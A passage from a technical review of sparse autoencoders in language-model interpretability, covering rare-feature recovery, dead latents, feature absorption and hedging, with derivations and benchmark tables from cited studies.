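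Michaud and colleagues also give the best reply to this worry. The manifolds that absorbed thousands of latents were hollow spheres, on which the feature always had the same strength. When the team let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension of the manifold, enough for one in the positive and one in the negative direction along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

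They also looked for tiling in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. Latents that tile a small manifold should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbors, but few of Gemma Scope's latents had such close neighbors. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a near-duplicate, and in the one they examined closely, each near-duplicate was dead. In an image model, many more latents had close neighbors, but these may have been plain copies, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

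We don't know whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. For α, they observed that the frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another, and inferred an α of 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because they define the exponent as −(1 + α), so these exponents would make α negative, which is outside the harmful regime. A more speculative estimate, from the rate at which language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34, above the measured β of about 0.05. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies if latents split, merge or tile features.

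The model also makes the strong assumptions that each latent serves only one feature and that features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The second assumption excludes superposition, the problem that SAEs are supposed to solve. If the subspaces aren't perpendicular, the loss no longer splits into one term per feature, and an SAE may reach a lower loss by letting features share latents. The model is most useful for showing that a larger SAE won't necessarily find proportionally more features.

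### Variation spread over many dimensions

A strong signal can also fall below the cutoff if it consists of many weak parts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, proved this for a simplified model of the activations that occur while a language model reasons step by step. Each activation has two parts:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which often appears in reasoning text. The vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, including the phrasing and how the argument breaks into steps. g is random, with an average squared length of one, and spreads evenly over r dimensions perpendicular to v₁. The SAE's dictionary is perfect, with one latent direction for the cue and one for each of the r dimensions.

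Under an L1 penalty, the best code reduces the size of every coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one coordinate of size a, so it loses only λ/2. The varying part has r coordinates with a typical size of b/√r, which shrinks as r grows even though their combined strength stays the same. Ma and colleagues show that the expected squared length of what the code keeps of this part is at most

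$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{r}}{2b}$$

With λ = 0.4 and b = 1, a cue of strength 1 would keep 64% of its squared length, according to the exact formula in the proof.

| Dimensions of the varying part (r) | Share of its squared length that the code keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 100 | 1.2% |
| 400 | less than 0.001% |

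With 100 dimensions, a typical coordinate is 0.1 and the cutoff is 0.2. The cutoff removes all but unusually large coordinates, and those lose most of their size. The dictionary contains every direction needed for a perfect reconstruction, so the sparsity penalty alone causes the error.

TopK has a similar effect, but the guarantee is much weaker. Ma and colleagues prove that k active latents capture on average at most a fraction (k/r)(2 ln 2r + 2) of the varying part. For 32 active latents and 1,000 dimensions, this bound is 55%. The actual share for such random data is about 20%, because the largest 3% of coordinates contain far more than 3% of the squared length.

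The theorem assumes that the variation has no preferred directions, which makes it about as hard to represent sparsely as possible. Real reasoning may consist of recurring patterns, such as checking a result or trying a special case. An SAE could learn a separate latent for each pattern, and each pattern would then be a single strong coordinate, like the cue. The suppression depends on λ√r/b, so it disappears if the varying part is strong enough or the penalty is small enough. The theorem also covers only the best possible code for a fixed dictionary, not how an SAE learns its dictionary or how well its encoder finds the code.

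A complex feature can also occupy few dimensions. Parity is complex, but a network can store the answer along one direction, and the theorem then doesn't apply. Some of the suppressed variation may also be irrelevant to the model's conclusions, as differences in phrasing often are. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for their experiments on latents that respond to reasoning text. It gives a reason to suspect that such a latent responds to the cue instead of the reasoning.

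### Features that share dimensions

The results so far rely on perpendicular directions, and superposition has none to spare. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied features that share dimensions. In their model, the activation is Wx, where x lists the true feature strengths and the columns of W are the feature directions. Their SAE has no biases and no L1 penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They assumed that features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or regular shapes such as a triangle, and concluded that the SAE minimizes its loss by adopting the true feature directions as its latents. Its latents then take the values

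$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Even with the right directions, these values can be wrong. In one of their examples, the first feature has a dimension to itself and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If the true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the latents take the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature has shrunk from the strongest to the weaker of the two that remain, and the third has vanished.

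The reconstruction in this example is perfect, though Cui and colleagues draw a different lesson from the example. The activation really is (0.5, 0.2), and strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation. No method could recover the true strengths from it, and neither could later layers that receive only this activation. The network lost the information before the SAE received the activation, so the example doesn't show an SAE missing something the network could still use.

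Their other example does show a failure of the SAE. Three features point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents take the values 0.3, 0 and 0, which leaves a quarter of the activation's squared length unexplained. Values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on the same three directions would have reconstructed the activation exactly. The encoder can't find these values because it calculates each latent's value in one step, without adjusting for what the other latents will contribute.

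This example also shows that the theorem can't hold for every SAE with at least as many latents as features, although Cui and colleagues state it that generally. An SAE with a fourth latent could point its latents right, up, left and down and reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly. Without a sparsity penalty, that solution has a lower loss than the theorem's, even though its latents match none of the features. It would take a sparsity term to make the true directions preferable.

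Cui and colleagues do show that the true directions give perfect recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an activation almost never contains more than one feature and features therefore almost never interfere with each other. Rarity helps recovery here, whereas in the allocation model it makes a feature less likely to be learned. The two results are compatible because Cui and colleagues gave all features the same frequency and the same distribution of strengths. Their theorem covers the case where all features become rare together, so it can't predict which features an SAE will drop when some are rarer than others.

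This result requires all feature directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. At most 2n directions can satisfy this in n dimensions, which would allow 4,608 features in Gemma 2 2B, far fewer than the number of latents in a large dictionary. The requirement rules out even the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues observed, because its neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. Cui and colleagues' synthetic experiment exceeded the 2n limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, and still found that as sparsity increased, fewer features activated the same latent.

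To improve recovery when features are less sparse, they compared the SAE's loss with the loss it would have if it could reconstruct the features directly. With e for the errors in the feature strengths, x − z, the difference at the theorem's solution is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SAE} - \mathcal{L}_{features} = e^\top (W^\top W - I)\, e$$

In the example with the opposite pair, the squared error in the features is 1.28, while the SAE's loss is zero. The proposed remedy multiplies the reconstruction error in each dimension by a weight before squaring it, with lower weights for dimensions that several features share. This reduces the influence of the interference, but it can't help where the reconstruction error is already zero, because multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero.

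In practice, researchers don't know which dimensions the features share. Cui and colleagues use variance as a guide, reasoning that a dimension with high variance is more likely to represent a single feature. In Pythia-160M, weighting each dimension by its variance raised the latents' interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the layers. This score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from a short description of the latent.

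These weights make the training loss even less sensitive to weak features. An ordinary SAE already has less to gain from reconstructing a dimension with little variance. Because training squares the weighted error, a dimension with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much for an error of the same size. The interpretability score wouldn't reveal the missed features, because it covers only the latents that the SAE has learned.

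## Do sparse autoencoders learn rare features?

Tests on synthetic activations give the most direct answer, because researchers choose the features and know how often each one appears. In these tests, standard SAEs learn the common features but miss most of the rare ones, and can still explain most of the variance.

### When every feature is known

In their test with 3,200 synthetic features in 100 dimensions, Korznikov and colleagues chose a random direction for each feature and had about 20 features present at a time. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 3,200 latents, of which about 20 were active on average, to match the data. In a Matryoshka SAE, progressively larger groups of latents each have to reconstruct the activation on their own, which pushes common, general features into the first group.

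In the first version of the test, each feature was present on one input in 160. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In the second version, feature frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

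The TopK result is the better evidence about rarity, because TopK's recovery fell from nearly complete to less than half when only the feature frequencies changed. The other designs failed even when all features were equally common, so rarity can't be the whole reason they failed.

The score stays high because the rare features contribute so little to it. All features had the same distribution of strengths, so a feature's expected squared magnitude is proportional to its frequency p. On a logarithmic scale, the number of features with a frequency near p is proportional to 1/p, which cancels the p. The share of the total that comes from features rarer than some frequency q is then simply

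$$\frac{q - p_{min}}{p_{max} - p_{min}}$$

With the frequencies in this test, the formula gives the following shares.

| Features | Frequency of each | Share of expected squared magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Most common 9% | more than 1 input in 39 | 59% |
| Next 14% | 1 in 39 to 1 in 155 | 31% |
| Next 27% | 1 in 155 to 1 in 2,200 | 9.5% |
| Rarest 50% | less than 1 in 2,200 | 0.7% |

The rarest 77% of the features carry about 10% of the squared magnitude. If TopK found the most common 43%, the features it missed carried only 1.4%, so nearly all of its reconstruction error must have come from elsewhere, probably from the encoder, which has to work out which 20 of 3,200 overlapping features are present from only 100 numbers. The other designs recovered features that carry at most 59% of the squared magnitude and still reached the same score, so some of their latents must have reduced the error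 without matching any single feature. A sparse autoencoder can therefore explain 71% of the variance whether it finds 43% of the features or 8%.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

Nobody can count the features that an SAE recovers from a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that they had prevented from learning properly. In the most successful of these, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Gemma 2 2B's activation space is so large that a random direction is almost never close to any given feature. The researchers calculated a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the 73,728 latents could line up with a particular feature.

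This restricted SAE did nearly as well as an ordinary one. With BatchTopK and 160 active latents, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE. A language model's descriptions of its latents predicted their activations with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary SAE. The restricted SAE scored 0.66 to the ordinary SAE's 0.72 on finding a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 to 0.72 on editing facts such as which country a city is in.

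Ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance than restricted ones in all 30 comparisons across the layers and models tested. They also did significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons on single-latent probing and on editing, so these results don't show that ordinary training fails. But a dictionary of nearly random directions can score well on all of these tests, so a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's features, and even weaker evidence that it has found the rare ones. Restricted versions of TopK were just as competitive, so Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artifact of the simplified setup.

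### Can other methods recover the tail?

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger synthetic test, generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are related to one another, as those in a language model presumably are. Two-thirds belong to a hierarchy, in which a specific feature (such as "golden retriever") can be present only if its parent ("dog") is. Feature frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, falling as a power of the feature's rank to a minimum of about one input in 2,000.

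The standard SAE for this test has 4,096 latents, because the designers assume that an SAE for a language model always has fewer latents than the model has features. At least 12,288 features therefore can't have a latent of their own. The benchmark's main scores don't count these as failures. One score pairs latents with features one to one and averages the similarity over the pairs, which leaves out every feature without a partner. Another treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and averages over latents. A good result on either score shows that the latents are accurate, but neither score measures how many of the rarer features they cover.

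Even by this lenient standard, the SAEs did worse than linear probes. The second score is an F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information in a simple form that the SAEs didn't fully extract.

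It is still unclear which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same synthetic data, and TopK came first and Matryoshka last. They used a different similarity score and their own training settings, so the two rankings aren't directly comparable.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested SAEs on between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 present at a time. They varied the imbalance in frequency across four levels, from equal frequencies to a steep Zipfian distribution in which frequency is proportional to 1/rank. Existing SAEs did well when the features were few and about equally common, but recovery dropped sharply as the features became more numerous or their frequencies more unequal.

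The number of features mattered a great deal even when all features were equally frequent. The table gives the results for this case, where similarity is the average cosine similarity between true features and their paired latents.

| True features | Each present on | ReLU similarity | TopK similarity | Variance explained by TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2.0% of inputs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 81% |
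| 6,144 | 1.0% | 0.97 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 9,216 | 0.65% | 0.78 | 0.23 | 40% |
| 12,288 | 0.49% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 40% |

As the number of features grew, each one became rarer, because the number present at a time stayed the same. Their directions also became more crowded, and the experiment can't separate the effects of rarity and crowding. TopK's failure here shows that its near-perfect recovery in the smaller test doesn't generalize. At least in this case, the reconstruction score fell along with recovery, so the drop would have been some warning.

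Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of size and imbalance. It replaces the encoder with an iterative solver that searches for the best sparse set of latent values for each activation under the current dictionary. It then recalculates the values of the chosen latents without the L1 penalty, which removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes. After that, it updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty on pairs of latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

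This addresses the weakness in the example from Cui and colleagues, where the encoder computed each latent's value without adjusting for the others. Choi and colleagues also applied their solver to SAEs they had already trained. For a ReLU SAE that had learned nearly all of 3,072 features, the solver raised the explained variance from 66% to 89%. For a TopK SAE that had learned few of 9,216 features, recovery of feature values stayed at 0.05, where 1 is perfect. The solver can't recover features that the dictionary doesn't contain, so it has to be used during training.

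ConSDL succeeded on the same activations, so the failures of ordinary SAEs on these data were avoidable. But its rarest features were much more common than Korznikov and colleagues'. Even with the steepest imbalance and the most features, the rarest feature was present on roughly one input in 2,000. That is about 150 times as common as the rarest feature in the test where TopK recovered 43%, and about as common as the rarest in SynthSAEBench. These results don't show that ConSDL can find a feature that appears once in 100,000 inputs.

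Choi and colleagues measured whether separate training runs produced the same latents on real activations from four small vision and language models. ConSDL's dictionary directions were 18% more consistent than the average SAE's, but only 2% more consistent than the best competitor's. On the image model CLIP, about 9,000 ConSDL latents reappeared across runs, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. The examples they examined were finer divisions of familiar concepts. For instance, the ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate latents for features such as bottle necks and bubbles. Greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean wider coverage of rare features. Measuring consistency also can't reveal features that every run misses.

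### Limits of synthetic data

All three tests assume, as SAEs do, that an activation is a sum of feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard their benchmark as a lower bound. An SAE design that fails when the assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how much they overlap, so the benchmark's settings are guesses.

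None of these tests includes a feature that is rare but strong. Korznikov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues drew every feature's strength from the same distribution. In SynthSAEBench, the average strength falls slightly, from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest. Rarer features therefore almost always have lower variance, so we can't tell from these tests whether rarity or low variance makes SAEs miss a feature. The loss calculations in the previous section imply that enough strength would compensate for rarity, but these experiments don't test that prediction.

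Tests on synthetic activations also can't show whether the features an autoencoder misses would have mattered, because no model uses those features.

### Concepts that a language model knows

With a language model, researchers can start from a concept the model can correctly answer questions about and look for a matching latent. Anthropic researchers did this in 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to a web summary of their work, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents. An automated system wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description matched the concept.

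The model could name all the boroughs of London when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE, which had 34 million latents. Rarer concepts were less likely to have a latent, and the dictionary size needed to include a concept depended systematically on how often it appeared in the training data. The allocation model predicts this pattern, which here appears in a production model with a dictionary thousands of times larger than SynthSAEBench's.

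The test can give the wrong result for individual concepts. A borough's latent might have ranked sixth or had a poor description, or the information might be spread over several latents. The model might also recall some boroughs mainly in layers other than the one the SAE was trained on. These problems would make the 60% figure too low. They would explain the trend with frequency only if they affected rare concepts more than common ones. That is possible, because descriptions based on few examples may be worse. The model's ability to list the boroughs also doesn't prove that it represents each one as a separate feature.

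### More training data

A feature that appears once in 100 million tokens will turn up about five times in a typical SAE training run of 500 million tokens, which is very little to learn from. Training on more tokens would provide more examples, but it wouldn't make the feature more frequent, and the expected benefit of giving the feature a latent depends on its frequency and strength. If the best possible dictionary of a given size leaves the feature out, more training data brings the SAE closer to a dictionary without it.

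*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two SAEs minimize the same loss, one on all the data and one on a random fraction of it, their latents converge to the same set as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all of the best solutions contain the same latents. It does not show that the shared set matches the model's true features.

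They then trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. With only 5 million tokens, splice cost was already fairly close to the full-data SAE's, but the latents needed more tokens to settle. The researchers paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

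| Tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures are for Gemma 2 2B, and the other two models followed the same trend. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern within a single training run. After 5% of the steps, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Because reconstruction becomes good well before the latents stabilize, stopping training when the reconstruction score levels off may leave the dictionary undertrained.

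It is unknown whether the extra data helps with rare features specifically. Ghosh and colleagues used another SAE as the reference, so a feature missing from both would go unnoticed, and they didn't sort the latents by frequency. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from data and how much from longer training. They say they kept the number of optimization steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. At that batch size, 5 million tokens would allow only about 2,400 steps. Two of the three matched pairs they give as examples also have the same index in both SAEs. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same random values, which would make some latents match regardless of the data.

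Choosing the data differently could in principle give rare features more weight. Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly selects the activation farthest from those already chosen. Compared with random sampling, this made reconstruction worse but gave latents that were easier to describe in 79% of comparisons. However, it favored long activation vectors, and at the smallest budget the selected vectors were 29% longer than average. A weak feature hardly changes an activation's position, so this method would not specifically select inputs with a rare, weak feature. Training on text from a single domain raises the frequency of that domain's features more directly.

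### Why latents die

Rare features might also go missing because part of the dictionary is dead. The dead share was 7% in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, but only 0.1% in the Gemma SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced much of this variation to the activations. With the same SAE settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. The difference lies in the average activation μ. Before training, a latent with encoder direction w receives the input

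$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Only the second term depends on the input. In some models a few dimensions have large, nearly constant values, so the first term dominates. Latents that point away from μ then have negative values on every input and never activate, while latents that point strongly toward μ activate on every input. In a TopK SAE, these always-active latents fill the k available places, so latents with moderately positive values never activate either.

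Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. For a TopK SAE with n latents, of which k are active, they derived the approximate share that are dead before training begins:

$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 when the researcher checks 100,000 inputs. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, the formula gives an initial death rate of 84% at γ = 3 and 98% at γ = 15. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of the latents were dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.89.

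Some dead latents recover during training. Those that were inactive only because other latents outranked them recover fairly quickly, as the always-active latents shrink. Those whose values are always negative recover only once the SAE's bias, a learned vector that it subtracts from each activation, is close to μ, which takes longer when μ is larger. On synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

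Older remedies try to push dead latents back into use. Resampling periodically resets their weights to point toward inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. "Ghost gradients" train them through a separate reconstruction that uses only dead latents. Gao and colleagues added an extra loss term for dead latents, the auxiliary loss. Simon and colleagues found that it keeps further latents from dying but does not make the bias learn μ any faster, so it does little where the problem is worst. They instead set the bias to the center of the activations before training, which reduced initial deaths from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on the protein model ESM3.

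Centering still left 73% of latents dead at the start of training on Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the activation variance. Only latents aligned with those four components could activate. Rescaling the activations so that all components had equal variance left no dead latents at the start.

### Revived latents and missing features

When most of a dictionary's latents are dead, reviving them recovers features. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them well (an F1 score above 0.7). With 8,192 latents, centering raised the count from 73 to 127. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents found 100, more than the uncentered SAE with 8,192. Even in the best case, 60 concepts had no latent that met this threshold. The researchers don't report whether those concepts were rare, and ESM3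 may not represent all of them.

Dead latents can't explain much of what SAEs for language models miss. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without any dead latents on every language model they tested. In Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, reviving the dead 7% would have increased the number of working latents by less than 8%. If latents go to features roughly in order of variance, this would add only slightly to the list of learned features. The auxiliary loss is also a squared error, so it directs revived latents to the largest remaining variance, and a rare, weak feature is again among the last to be learned.

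A dictionary can have few dead latents and still cover few distinct features, because active latents can duplicate each other. In one experiment on CLIP, Choi and colleagues ran their method without the recalculation step or the penalty on similar latents. No latents died, but 9,270 of the 12,288 were near-duplicates of others.

Some remedies could even remove latents for rare features. A latent for a feature that appears once in ten million tokens will usually look dead in a check of a million, and resampling would overwrite it. In synthetic data, researchers can distinguish dead latents from latents for rare features because they know how often each feature appears. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso noticed that some apparently dead latents in their SAEs did activate occasionally. The rarest feature in their data should appear about 500 times in the million samples they checked, so a latent that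 never activates on those samples isn't a working detector for any of the features. In a language model, nobody knows how rare the rarest feature is, so a latent that never activates during a check could be wasted, or it could detect a rare feature that happened not to appear.

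## How do features that occur together get lost in one another?

An SAE can also miss a feature that has its own latent. Through absorption, that latent fails to activate on some inputs that have the feature, and a more specific latent activates instead. This happens most readily when one feature implies another, as "the token is *lion*" implies "the token starts with L".

### Why the loss favors gaps

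Suppose these two features have perpendicular directions of length one, and each has a strength of 1 when present. Ignoring other features, the activation for "lemon" is the parent direction, "starts with L". The activation for "lion" is the sum of the parent and child directions, which has length √2. An SAE whose decoder directions all have length one can rebuild that sum exactly in two ways.

| Solution | Parent latent on "lion" | Child latent on "lion" | L1 cost | Active latents |
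|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Child latent points along the sum | 0 | √2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |

Both solutions have the same squared error. The L1 penalty is lower with the single latent, by about 0.59λ for every "lion" in the data. TopK also favors the single latent, which frees one of the k places for another feature. But the parent latent then responds to "starts with L, unless the token is *lion*".

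Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave this effect its name and proved that it lowers the loss. Their proof moves gradually from separate latents (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1). The child's decoder direction gains δ times the parent direction, and the parent's encoder subtracts δ times the child direction. On "lion", the parent latent then has the value 1 − δ and the child latent the value 1, and the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. If both features are present on a fraction p₁₁ of inputs, and the parent alone on a fraction p₁₀, the expected L1 cost is

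$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 1, the penalty for each "lion" is 1 instead of √2, because the proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow to length √2. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, keeps the decoder directions at length one. The penalty for a "lion" is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1.

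The proof compares only the solutions along this one path, so Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on four synthetic features. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature could appear only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, its latent had a value of 1.00 on a typical input with the parent alone, but only 0.22 when the child was present too. Even when 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent, so that the child no longer strictly implied the parent, the parent's latent dropped to 0.67 when both were present.

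Absorption leaves gaps in the latent of the parent feature, which is at least as common as the child. It also requires the child to have its own latent. Absorption therefore damages the latents of common, general features and isn't a bias against rare ones.

### First letters in Gemma

To look for absorption in a language model, researchers need a property whose true value they know for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter, which Gemma 2 2B names reliably. Their prompts gave a few examples (such as "tartan" starting with T) and then a new word, and they recorded the activation at that word. They used linear probes as the ground truth for what the activations contained, training one for each letter on 80% of the tokens and testing it on the rest. Then they looked for the best latent for each letter in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

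On average, no SAE's letter latents did as well as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents were rarely wrong when they activated but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 caught more words but gave more false alarms.

One SAE had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It stayed at zero on the word "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent,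 setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the letter information that the "short" latent had absorbed.

Feature splitting is a milder problem, in which several specific latents in a large SAE replace one general latent in a smaller one. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". A classifier that used both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one that used only the better of the two, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. Splitting does little harm to detection, because someone looking for the feature can find both latents, but it uses up latents that could have represented something else.

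Chanin and colleagues therefore accounted for splitting before counting absorption. They first collected all the latents that noticeably improved the classifier for a letter, then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were zero. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and had a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

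This rate is probably too low, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb a feature. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it outputs its answer.

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they had trained on Qwen and Llama models. The absorption rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. In 2026, Jin and colleagues measured a rate of 19% in BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, of which 100 were active on average. A larger dictionary may therefore find more of the rare features while making the latents for general features less reliable.

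The reconstruction of "short" still contains the letter, so neither FVU nor splice cost reveals the gap. The gap matters when someone uses the latent as a detector or edits it. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. This fully changed the answer for some tokens and had no effect on others. If a latent for deception had similar gaps, a monitor that relied on it would miss the kinds of deception that had their own latents.

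### Hedging

When an SAE has too few latents, minimizing squared error can mix features in a different way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the extreme case of one latent for two features. One feature, the parent, was present on 25% of inputs, and the other, the child, was present on a fifth of those. Ideally, the latent would point along the parent's direction, but the trained latent also contained about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's.

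A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same direction, of length one, and there are no biases. If the child is present on a fraction q of the parent's inputs, the squared error is lowest when the latent tilts toward the child by an angle θ, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{1 - q}$$

When q = 0.2, the latent tilts 13 degrees from the parent's direction toward the child's, so it contains 0.24 times as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. The average squared error is 24% lower than with a latent that points exactly at the parent, because the reconstruction is much better on inputs with both features and only slightly worse on inputs with the parent alone. Raising the L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the tilt doesn't make the latent activate any more often.

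By the same formula, the tilt is about half a degree if the child is present on 1% of the parent's inputs. So when a rare feature has no latent of its own, hedging adds almost none of it to the latent of a common feature it accompanies, unless the rare feature is much stronger.

Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. When two features tended to appear together, the single latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When they tended to appear apart, the latent took on a negative amount of the missing feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help. In both cases, an SAE with two latents learned both features correctly.

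Adding latents to a sparse autoencoder worsens absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, but reduces hedging, which comes from squared error.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. The result was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

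In a separate test they added one latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction had responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. This is the kind of overlap expected from hedging. But a feature that splits between an old latent and a new one could cause a similar shift, so the measurement may not isolate hedging completely.

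### The wrong number of active latents

Mixing can also occur in an SAE that has a latent for every feature, if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions, with an average of 11 present at a time. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all of them. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for frequent features were especially bad. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

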